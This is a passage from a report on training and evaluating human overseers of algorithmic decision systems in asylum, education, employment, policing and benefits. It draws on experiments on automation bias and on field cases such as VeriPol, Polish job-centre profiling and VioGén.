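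A list of rights would not be enough to train an overseer. It is more useful to start with the rights closest to the decision, then work out which domain rules put them into practice and how a mistake might appear in a file. For the systems that FRA studied, this suggests the following minimum:

| Field | Rights closest to the decision | Rules the overseer needs to know | Possible sign of an error |
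|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | Asylum; protection from removal; rights of the child | How credibility affects a claim; how an applicant can contest evidence; when to assess a child's interests individually | The file treats a dialect result as proof of lying, despite documents that support the applicant |
| Education | Education; rights of the child; integration of people with disabilities | How scores affect placement and support; what adjustments a disabled child is entitled to; how parents can object | A child with dyslexia gets a low score and no teacher has checked it |
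| Employment | Freedom to choose an occupation; non-discrimination; workers' right to information | Which selection criteria are lawful; what counts as indirect discrimination; when to adjust a test for a disability | An applicant ranks low because of a career break that has no bearing on the job |
| Law enforcement | Presumption of innocence and right of defence; liberty; effective remedy | What justifies suspicion; who has to prove what; when a witness becomes a suspect | The score is the only reason for suspecting someone |
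| Public benefits | Social security and social assistance; good administration; effective remedy | Who qualifies; what evidence the agency may demand; how to give reasons and explain an appeal | An automated summary omits a health condition that affects the claim |

Asylum officers, teachers, recruiters, police officers and caseworkers learn most of the rules in the third column in their ordinary training. Experienced staff may know these rules but never have considered how a score could lead them to break one. A course could therefore spend less time reteaching the rules and more on files in which the system's output conflicts with them.

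### A theft report that a program scores as false

One of the law enforcement systems in FRA's study estimates whether a report to the police is false, mostly in cases of theft or burglary where the police suspect insurance fraud. FRA does not name it, but the description closely matches VeriPol, which Spain's National Police introduced in 2018. According to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), the police stopped using it on 21 October 2024, during FRA's fieldwork. The interior ministry said this was because VeriPol was not valid in judicial proceedings. Its use had already fallen from 49,702 reports in 2019 to 3,762 in 2022.

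The case is still useful for training because much is known about how VeriPol worked. Its developers took 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, which an experienced officer had sorted into true and false, and used statistics to find the words more common in each group. "Lawyer", "insurance" and "barely" made a report look more likely to be false, while mentioning a bus or a number plate made it look more likely to be true. AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* reports that, on this data, the program labelled 5% of true reports as false and 11% of false reports as true.

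The chance that a flag is right depends on how many reports are false, though an officer might conclude that it is about 95%. Official figures put the share of false reports at about 4% in 2015, according to the University of Valencia study *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025). Out of 1,000 reports, 40 would then be false, and the program would flag about 36 of them. It would also flag 48 of the 960 true reports, so more than half of the people it flagged would be genuine victims.

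The developers thought that the real share of false reports might be about 57%, the figure for the police department with the most success in exposing them. At that rate, about 96% of flags would be correct. Martínez Garay doubts this assumption, which also relied on police leaving most robberies unsolved. Civio reports that in a 2017 pilot in Malaga and Murcia, 83.54% of the people whose reports the program flagged confessed. If all the confessions were true and the error rates were the same, this would fit roughly 22% of reports being false. Overseers do not need to do these calculations for every file, but they should know that a program with a low error rate can still produce many wrong flags.

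Suppose a tourist who speaks little Spanish tells the police that someone snatched her bag. The officer who takes the report also sees the program's score, which makes him the overseer. Her case could go wrong at five points. The rules that follow are EU minimum standards, and national law adds detail to them.

The officer begins by writing down the complainant's account. Officers told AlgorithmWatch that they never transcribe a complainant's words exactly, so the program analyses the officer's text. The EU's Victims' Rights Directive entitles her to report the theft in a language she understands or with linguistic help. Non-discrimination and access to justice are at stake. If she gets no help, the file may contain four short sentences, no description of the thief and the phrase "barely saw him", all of which could reflect her vocabulary. The officer should ask whose words the program will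 score. He can retake the statement with an interpreter before running the program.

The program then flags the report. Like the GDPR, EU data protection law for the police restricts serious decisions based solely on automated processing. The presumption of innocence also matters, because the flag suggests that the tourist has committed an offence. An error would look like a high score for an ordinary account that no independent fact contradicts. The officer should ask what reason he would have to doubt her without the score. If he has none, he can override the flag, record why and investigate the theft as usual, for example by looking for camera footage.

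Suppose he calls her back to explain some inconsistencies instead. Pretending to be the victim of an offence is itself a crime under Article 457 of the Spanish Penal Code, so once he suspects her of it, she is a suspect as well as a possible victim. Her right of defence is then at stake, and EU rules entitle her to know that she is a suspect, to remain silent, and to have a lawyer and an interpreter. If he kept interviewing her only as a victim, the file would show a victim's statement that turns into a confession partway through, with no record that anyone had explained her rights. The officer needs to ask himself whether he is still interviewing a victim. If not, he can stop, tell her what he suspects and continue only when she can use her rights.

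This is perhaps the most important step because of how the police confirmed VeriPol's results. An interior ministry source told AlgorithmWatch that the police classified a report as false only once the complainant admitted it was false. If a frightened tourist gave in and falsely confessed, her case would have looked like a success for the program.

Next, the officer has to decide whether to refer her for prosecution. Under the presumption of innocence, the prosecution must prove guilt and any doubt must benefit the suspect. A weak file might contain only the score and some differences between her two statements, which could be due to different interpreters. He can test the file by asking what evidence would remain without the score. If little remains, he can recommend against prosecution and keep the theft investigation open.

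Finally, the police may close the theft case. The Victims' Rights Directive provides for a review of decisions not to prosecute, although the details depend on the victim's role under national law. If she faces prosecution herself, her lawyer needs access to the evidence. Her right to an effective remedy is at stake, and there is a sign of an error if the closing note leaves out the program. The officer should ask whether she or her lawyer could tell from the file that a program had scored her report. He can record its use, give reasons for the decision and tell her how to challenge it.

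Members of the public saw the importance of that last step. FRA asked six people in the Netherlands about AI in employment, six in Spain about AI in policing and six in Sweden about AI in education. The Spanish participants saw a lack of transparency as the main risk of the false-report system. One wondered how anyone could complain about a system they did not know existed, and another wanted the official notification to include a link for appeals. The participants are too few to represent public opinion, but they raised a practical problem that police interviewees had mentioned only indirectly.

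Checking whether the program wrongly flagged foreigners more often than other people would be a job for someone with access to all the scores.

VeriPol's training seems to have prepared officers poorly for this work. Many told AlgorithmWatch that they had not received proper training, and part of the course taught officers to write reports that the program could process. This might make the scores more consistent, but it would not help an officer recognise when a victim had become a suspect.

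The experts whom FRA interviewed disagreed about the risks. One, who had helped to develop a false-report system, thought they were very limited because officers are also biased when they judge reports without AI. That comparison is fair for bias, but it does not address whether the person under suspicion knows about it and has a chance to answer the evidence. Another expert said that the deployer had carried out no assessment because it believed that the system did not process personal data, a belief that a third expert disputed. If the deployer was wrong, it failed to assess the risks because it misunderstood the scope of data protection law.

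### Requests for guidance and reliance on human oversight

Interviewees in every field except law enforcement said they needed guidance on assessing their systems' effects on fundamental rights. Those in law enforcement did not agree that such an assessment was necessary.

Several interviewees wanted a template or checklist, like the ones they already used for data protection. A deployer in education suggested an AI service that would interview staff about risks and evaluate their answers. Others did not want more general advice. One person in public benefits felt they were "somewhat drowning" in well-meaning guidelines and regulations, and a deployer in asylum said it was no help to be told that confirmation bias is bad.

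Templates can remind people of rights they would otherwise overlook. One expert's organisation uses a questionnaire covering 50 rights, which starts with what the system does and excludes irrelevant rights. But someone must still be able to answer the questions. In a Dutch pilot that FRA cites, some government organisations lacked the expertise to carry out this kind of assessment.

Requests for guidance on bias were more technical. Interviewees in the employment field pointed out that there are many ways to measure fairness, and one deployer said that ten metrics could give ten different results. Removing bias on one ground can also affect bias on others. Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity, which an organisation may not hold and cannot force people to disclose. One provider used nationality as a substitute for ethnicity but admitted it was not a very good one.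 Overseers cannot resolve these problems case by case, but they need to know which groups the organisation has tested for and which it has not.

Several people in education wanted training in how to do rights assessments, and a deployer in migration wanted users to learn how to handle personal information. FRA reports no request for training in the law specific to their field. Staff may already know that law well, or they may not have seen the need, since people are unlikely to ask for training on a right that has not occurred to them. A survey of what staff want to learn would therefore be a poor basis for designing a course.

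Many interviewees relied on human oversight as a general safeguard, supported by instructions, video demonstrations and, in some cases, checks by a second person. Some argued that their system was not high-risk because a person made the final decision. One interviewee in public benefits was less sure, saying that perhaps a person "just presses the button" and accepts what the AI suggests. FRA also found in the 2020 study that public officials stressed the importance of human review but rarely described what it involved.

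These interviews record what people say about oversight but don't measure how well they do it. Someone who cannot name a right may still protect it in their work. FRA also found that most interviewees did not make clear why they had chosen particular safeguards or whether anyone had tested them. It concludes that human oversight cannot be the only safeguard and calls for better-resourced regulators.

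Relying on overseers is particularly risky when the organisation has not worked out what they should look for. If a school has never considered how a reading system could affect the right to education, its training will probably explain what the score means and how to correct it, but may not cover what a teacher should do when a wrong score is about to put a child in the wrong group. One safeguard interviewees listed was telling staff clearly that the final responsibility was theirs. This would make the teacher answerable for the mistake but would not help her notice it.

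## Experiments on whether training improves oversight

Interviews can show which rights come to mind, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a course helps people catch more bad outputs. The experiment must also measure how often people object to sound outputs, because someone who objected to everything would catch every bad one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore treats oversight as a signal detection problem. Psychologists use signal detection to study how well people pick out a faint signal from background noise. Applied to oversight, it measures an overseer's ability to tell bad outputs from sound ones separately from her readiness to object.

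### Measuring detection

The method starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong or unfair outputs that the overseer objects to. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that she objects to.

Suppose every output arouses some suspicion in her, and unfair outputs arouse more on average, although the two groups overlap. She objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the distance between the two averages is her sensitivity:

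d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. If d′ is zero, she objects to unfair and sound outputs equally often. Her threshold, measured up from the average sound output, is −z(F).

In an invented example, the benefits agency's program produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them unfair. The table compares the office before training with the same office after two different courses.

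| | H | F | Unfair outputs caught (of 50) | Sound outputs challenged (of 950) | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.10 | 20 | 95 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| After a course that only makes staff more suspicious | 0.60 | 0.22 | 30 | 209 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| After a course that teaches staff to recognise unfairness | 0.60 | 0.10 | 30 | 95 | 1.53 | 1.28 |

Staff catch ten more unfair outputs after either course. But only about one in eight of their objections is justified after the first course, compared with about one in four after the second. An examiner who planted errors and counted only how many of them staff found would give both courses the same mark.

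The override rate would be even more misleading. It is 11.5% before training, 23.9% after the first course and 12.5% after the second, so a manager who saw only that figure might conclude that the second course had hardly worked. Override rates from real agencies have the same problem, since usually nobody knows which outputs were wrong.

Extra suspicion can still be worthwhile. If each challenge takes ten minutes to check, the first course adds almost 21 hours of work for the office, and ten more people avoid an unfair decision. Many people would accept that trade. However, the agency could probably get the same result by telling staff to object more often, without paying for a course.

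Researchers can often establish which outputs are inaccurate, but establishing which are unfair is harder. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, discusses an example from Langer and colleagues in which a provider sets a minimum selection rate for minority groups. A hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair under the provider's rule, although inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer or her supervisor often has to decide whether the gap shows real unfairness, and it is unclear whether the provider's view binds them. Until someone settles that, nobody can say whether the overseer's objection is a hit or a false alarm.

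### Warnings about error and bias

Training can be as brief as a one-sentence warning. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested several such warnings in three experiments. Participants played clinicians who had to classify fictitious tissue samples as positive or negative, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples, including ten of a type it always got wrong. Participants then classified 25 more without its advice. "Bias" here meant a systematic error about a kind of tissue, which is much simpler than discrimination against a group of people.

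In the second experiment, half of the 198 people recruited online read a warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. They followed the wrong advice about 17% of the time, compared with about 30% for the others. H, the share of wrong advice that participants did not follow, was therefore about 0.83 with the warning and 0.70 without it. F, the share of correct advice they did not follow, was between 1% and 2% in both groups. A rough calculation from these averages gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.1 with the warning and 2.8 without it.

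The warning improved people's ability to spot errors, rather than only making them more suspicious, even though it contained no information about tissue. They probably already had the skill. Everyone had passed a practice test, and the right answer was visible on the screen, so the warning presumably made them look. A caseworker who reads the same warning can check a sum in the same way, but she can't check for indirect discrimination unless she knows what it is.

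The wording of a warning may matter too. In the first experiment, with 175 university students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, a second read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither statement. The groups accepted wrong advice 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The third group later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, the closest of the three estimates to the true rate of 17%, so people can know roughly how often a system errs and still accept its wrong advice.

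The warning protected people only partly. In the third experiment, with 243 people, participants who had read the warning and used the AI made more errors than a group that worked without the AI. The AI's mistakes also kept affecting people after they stopped using it. When Vicente and Matute switched it off in the second experiment, participants who had read the warning misclassified about 14% of the samples that it used to get wrong, compared with about 28% for those who hadn't read it. The participants were lay people with nothing at stake who took part for about 15 minutes, so the experiments can't show whether a warning still works after months of routine use.

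### Professionals who knew that their AI discriminated

The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending comes closer to the work of overseers. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers paid human resources staff according to the chosen applicant's sums, and bankers according to the applicant's repayment.

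Some 460 participants chose without AI. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the researchers' conference paper on the same experiment, explains that they told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The researchers also showed participants how much weight the model gave each characteristic.

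This information made no measurable difference to how far people followed the advice. Even when a model strongly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rate was no higher for the fair model than for the generic one, and participants rated the two models as equally fair. The low rate of agreement suggests that automation bias was not the main problem, and the researchers describe the pattern as aversion to algorithms.

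The recommendations nevertheless affected whom participants chose. The generic model made them less likely to choose Italians. Its effect on women is less certain because the published accounts differ. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women, and the fair model removed that preference. According to the conference paper and the report's summary, the generic model put women at a disadvantage. According to the report's detailed analysis, it mainly offset the earlier preference and clearly reversed it only among male participants.

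Knowing about the discrimination did not help, perhaps partly because the bankers had no financial reason to distrust the generic model. If they had always followed it, they would have earned about 120 points on average, compared with the 110 they did earn. Discrimination can't have been a new subject to most of them, since 71% worked for companies with a diversity policy. The experiment tested what people do when they know about a risk to others but gain nothing by acting on it, as in many workplaces. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend training to reinforce fairness norms, but the experiment did not test this, since no group received any training.

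The experiment also casts doubt on the common practice of evaluating courses by questionnaire. How much participants said they had relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they had followed it. An agency that asked its caseworkers whether they now think critically about the scores would learn little about how they use the scores.

### A 20-hour course for physicians

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate outputs critically. The results appeared in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

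The 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, a summary for doctors. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group then scored the reasoning.

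Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Everyone in the trial had taken the training, so there was no untrained group to show whether the course prevented a much larger loss or had no effect. The trial does show that physicians can still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of AI literacy training. This matters for Article 4 of the AI Act, since few employers are likely to offer their staff that much.

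A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same kind of method to test something an employer could add to a course. All 72 physicians had AI training and saw ChatGPT recommendations, which contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the recommendation's likely accuracy. They scored 7.6 points higher on average than the other half, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

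The traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, so it gave physicians information about each case that their training could not. This approach may work well for diagnoses. A benefits office would first need models that could recognise an unfair output. If those models had the same blind spots as the scoring program, the light would be green for the cases that most needed attention.

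### Expertise and independent judgement

Knowledge of the field itself may offer more protection than courses about AI, which seem to offer only a little. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. With wrong advice, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

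The three experience groups started within three points of each other, so the experienced readers' advantage was mostly in resisting bad advice. This is encouraging for training in domain rules, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The study also compared levels of experience rather than training, and people who stay in a job for many years may differ from those who leave, so the comparison can't show what teaching would achieve.

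Teachers have a similar difficulty even when the correct answer is in front of them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece, with about 20 years' experience on average, to review a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed whether each of the pupil's five answers was correct, so a teacher could work out the fair mark by counting. The fair mark was 8 for half of the teachers, which made the existing mark too harsh, and 2 for the others, which made it too generous. The researchers also randomly attributed the mark to either a colleague or an algorithm.

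A teacher who left the harsh mark of 5 unchanged would have been three points from the fair mark. On average, teachers finished about 1.4 points from the fair mark when they thought a colleague had given the 5, and about 1.6 when they thought an algorithm had. Using a regression, the researchers estimated that the algorithm label increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks.

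The teachers therefore deferred to the algorithm more when its mistake hurt the pupil. Caseworkers who behaved the same way would be slower to correct a score that wrongly delays a payment than one that wrongly allows it, but nobody has shown that caseworkers do this. Deference was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to be wary of literacy courses that mainly make staff comfortable with AI.

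Another popular remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the system's output. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance suggests this as a way to find out whether overseers exercise their own judgement. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also improves overseers' decisions. They told 48 physicians and final-year medical students that an AI was 96% accurate, then asked them to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with its help. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and then zero.

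Participants' accuracy fell too, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also the hit rate there. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall, and in the last block participants who judged first were less accurate (52%) than those who saw the AI's answer first (65%). Their initial answers were about as accurate as before, but they lost accuracy when they revised them.

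After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that they had noticed the decline. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which suggests that some blamed themselves for the growing disagreement. The 96% figure may have contributed to this, as the more favourable wording may have in Vicente and Matute's first experiment.

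The method did work as a diagnostic tool, because without the initial answers nobody would have known that participants were abandoning correct ones. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to notice that a system is failing, because they can track its results across many patients. They also suggest testing dedicated training that clarifies the overseer's role, which their participants did not receive.

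### Earlier experiments on courses and on awareness of discrimination

Two older studies concern the kinds of staff whom oversight laws cover. The first, *Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?* (Towler and colleagues, 2019), reviewed 11 courses that agencies were already buying for staff who compare photographs of faces in police, security and intelligence work. It then measured accuracy before and after four representative courses, among 152 novices and 236 specialist trainees.

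Courses of an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, yet 93% of trainees believed that they had improved. A three-day course produced small gains that varied from test to test. The AI Act requires two trained people to verify a biometric match. If both have taken a half-day course, there is little reason to expect them to be better at it than before, and they may be more confident.

The second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), is rare in including a large sample of civil servants. It reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than advice from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this but also found a bias the researchers call selective adherence, in which participants followed advice more readily when it matched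 stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

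If the researchers are right, officials treated advice differently because they knew of a rights violation in their own field. No other experiment here comes as close to showing this. But the researchers could not assign exposure to the scandal at random, so civil servants may differ from the general public in other ways, or may have answered carefully because discrimination was in the news. It is also unclear how long such alertness would last. At best, the result is a reason to try teaching caseworkers about real failures in their field and to measure the effect.

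### The missing test of rights training

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training in fundamental rights. The physicians' course mostly taught knowledge of the system, with some critical evaluation of its outputs. Vicente and Matute's messages warned of errors and bias in a sentence or two. The mammogram study compared levels of experience in the field and included no training. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned overseers to training in fundamental rights, for example on how indirect discrimination or the presumption of innocence applies to the outputs they review, and then counted their hits and false alarms.

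An agency could feasibly test whether training in law and rights improves oversight. It could give some caseworkers a course on the scoring program alone, and others a course of the same length that also covered benefits law and rights risks. All would then review the same files. Some files would contain unfair outputs, such as a high score based only on irregular earnings that the law permits. Others would contain outputs that looked odd but were sound, to distinguish caseworkers who had learned to recognise unfairness from those who had only become more suspicious. Lawyers who knew the field would have to agree beforehand on which outputs were unfair.

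If the course raised H from 0.40 to 0.60, as in the invented example, researchers would need about 97 responses to unfair outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual significance level. This assumes that the responses are independent. One caseworker's answers tend to resemble each other, so the real number would be higher, but a large agency could collect enough. Detecting a smaller improvement would require many more responses.

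Planting unfair outputs saves a lot of time. If only 5% of ordinary outputs were unfair, each group would have to review about 1,900 of them to see 97 unfair ones. But planting also changes the task by making errors more common. Wrong advice made up a sixth of the recommendations in Vicente and Matute's experiments and half of those that the physicians in the flawed group could consult. People who rarely see an error may watch less closely, so hit rates are probably higher in experiments than in real offices.

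### Green's argument for justifying systems first

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, draws a much stronger conclusion from the evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight functions these policies give them. They do not reliably judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and their own biases affect their decisions to override it.

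On this view, requiring human oversight can do more harm than not requiring it. The requirement reassures agencies and the public that a flawed system is safe because a person is formally in control. When the system fails, the agency can blame that person, who had little chance of preventing the failure. Green would therefore place the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public could then review the justification, and the system would need approval before the agency could use it.

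Some of the later experiments support the claim that people can't do the job. In the Joint Research Centre's study, removing gender from the model improved equal treatment of men and women more than telling professionals that the model used it. In the heart-sound study, most participants did not notice that the AI had stopped working. Other results fit the claim less well. Greek teachers corrected roughly half of a harsh error even when they attributed it to an algorithm, and a short warning reduced mistakes in a task that people understood. Whether these partial successes are good enough depends on what a missed error does to the person affected.

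Defenders of oversight can reply that researchers have rarely tested it under the conditions it needs. Most experiments change one factor at a time and use participants who weren't selected for the role. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), the study from which the EDPS took its four conditions, describes the benefits of training as inconsistent, as one would expect if training helps only when the other conditions are met. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment had the information and were free to override the system, but had no incentive to protect anyone. Robodebt's staff had the knowledge but not their managers' support. Perhaps well-chosen overseers with good training and real authority would do much better than either group.

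The reply predicts a result that nobody has yet obtained. That supports running more experiments, but it is a weak basis for relying on overseers in the meantime. Green's second requirement would make agencies obtain that result. The reply also doesn't address his first requirement. If an agency should not be scoring claimants for fraud at all, a skilled overseer will correct some of the scores and make the rest easier for the agency to defend.

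A difficulty with Green's proposal is that caseworkers go on deciding without the system while an agency collects evidence, and they make mistakes too. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals without AI picked applicants who performed no better than randomly chosen ones would have, and they were less likely to choose someone from the other country. An agency that had to justify a system would therefore need to compare the system and its overseers with the decisions staff already make, but few agencies measure how fair those decisions are.

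## Field studies of caseworkers and police using algorithms

Field studies seldom establish which outputs were wrong, so, unlike experiments, they rarely yield hit and false-alarm rates. They are more useful for explaining why people who distrust a system still accept what it recommends.

### Profiling in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, every public job centre in Poland used a program that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". People in profile II could get the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. People in profile I could get job placement and, if staff could justify it, some other services. People in profile III did not have to look for work but could not join the regular programmes, and the special programmes meant for them hardly existed. In January 2018 HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reported that a third of the unemployed were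 in profile III. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely than others to be placed there.

An adviser interviewed each person and completed a 24-question form. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, such as age and education, and the adviser chose from standard answers to the other 16 questions. A hidden formula turned the answers into points and recommended a profile. The adviser made the final decision, but had to justify it only if she chose a different profile.

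Job centre staff changed fewer than 4% of the algorithm's profiles. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why staff changed so few even though they were critical of the algorithm. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

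The ministry's evaluations that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite cover 2014 to 2016. The government withdrew the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that an act of parliament, rather than a minister's regulation, must specify the personal data used for profiling. The system also used simple rules, with no machine learning. But the adviser was in much the same position as the benefits caseworker under the AI Act, since both see a score and have a formal right to disagree with it.

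Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) returned to the case in *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study that combines qualitative evidence with statistics. Sztandar-Sztanderska argues that earlier research, which concentrated on automation bias, neglected the setting in which caseworkers oversee a system, and identifies four groups of factors that affect this oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The history of the Polish system includes examples of each.

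The law told job centres to give each person "appropriate" help for their needs, but defined neither "appropriate" nor "needs". Ministry officials had adjusted the formula to put a fixed share of the unemployed in each profile, at first 20% in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska count the policy's ambiguity and the electronic surveillance of staff among the reasons for the low override rate. Advisers who know that their corrections are recorded have a reason to make few of them. Funding was also limited. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any of the programmes at stake, so moving someone into profile II might have gained them nothing.

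Local managers interpreted the ministry's policy for their staff, and some discouraged or forbade overrides. Workloads were heavy, and accepting the algorithm's recommendation was always quicker because staff had to justify their decision only when they departed from it.

Advisers differed in how far they regarded the decision as their own. Some entered answers that would produce the profile they thought right. This let an experienced adviser apply her judgement, but it hid her disagreement from the ministry, because the statistics would show an accepted recommendation instead of an override.

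Advisers did not know the formula, so they could not tell which answers had put someone in profile III. The form also required single answers about complicated lives, such as one main obstacle to returning to work, chosen from 22 options.

One question on the form asked what the person could do to improve their chances of finding work, and the ministry's handbook listed "undertake work without a contract" among the answers that showed a good attitude. Polish labour law requires a written contract, so an adviser who knew that rule could see that the form rewarded people for accepting illegal employment. She could then correct that person's profile but not the question, so the formula would treat the next person in the same way.

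Other faults could not be detected from single files. An expert in employment law would not have discovered the fixed proportions. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable. The designers had misapplied a psychometric model, a statistical tool for measuring traits such as attitudes, and had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses. Finding this out took statistical training and access to the ministry's documents.

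The advisers' reluctance mattered more because people had no right of appeal against their profile, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. If the adviser did not correct a mistake, the person affected had few other ways to fix it.

### VioGén and the protection of women in Spain

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. By January 2020 it had processed 600,000 cases, of which about 61,000 were active, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. The Spanish Interior Ministry's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* explains that each risk level has specific protection measures and that police reassess the risk periodically. A woman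 at a higher level may get regular patrols near her home and access to a shelter. If her risk is underestimated, she gets less protection than she needs from the day of the assessment.

An officer can affect the result at two points. The first is before the system calculates a score, when the officer goes through a form with the woman and marks each indicator as present or not present. The 2020 version had 39 indicators, and making the report took at least a couple of hours. The Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* criticises the assumption that women understand the indicators and answer clearly. A woman who is frightened or depends on her attacker for money may play down what happened. An officer who understands domestic violence is more likely to notice this and ask again, rather than mark "not present" and leave the system to calculate a low score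 from wrong information.

Officers can override the VioGén score, but the outside audit found that they kept it in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* gives some reason for concern about that figure. It cites critics who say that officers seldom have any education in gender-based violence and that some rely blindly on the software. Several cases that VioGén classed as low-risk have ended in the killing of women or children. The report also notes that almost nobody believes things would be better without the system, which gives police a structured way to divide limited protection.

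Victims could rarely correct mistakes in their own assessments. A *New York Times* investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found that the victims it interviewed seldom knew what part the algorithm had played in their cases. A woman who does not know that her risk level came from a form cannot point out that the officer misunderstood one of her answers.

Spain's National Police and Civil Guard both have specialised teams for violence against women. These teams should do better than general officers, especially at interviews, because they meet many victims and can learn how fear affects an account. However, there appear to be no published figures comparing the two groups' overrides of the algorithm or the accuracy of their forms. Specialised teams also cannot take every report, particularly in small towns and at night.

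VioGén's users are becoming more varied as municipal police forces join. Maspalomas24h (2026) reports that in San Bartolomé de Tirajana, Gran Canaria, protecting victims had fallen mainly to the Civil Guard until the local police joined the system. The national government promised local officers specialised training in its "use and functionality". These officers know the area well, but a course on using the software would not by itself teach them how to interview someone whose attacker is waiting at home.

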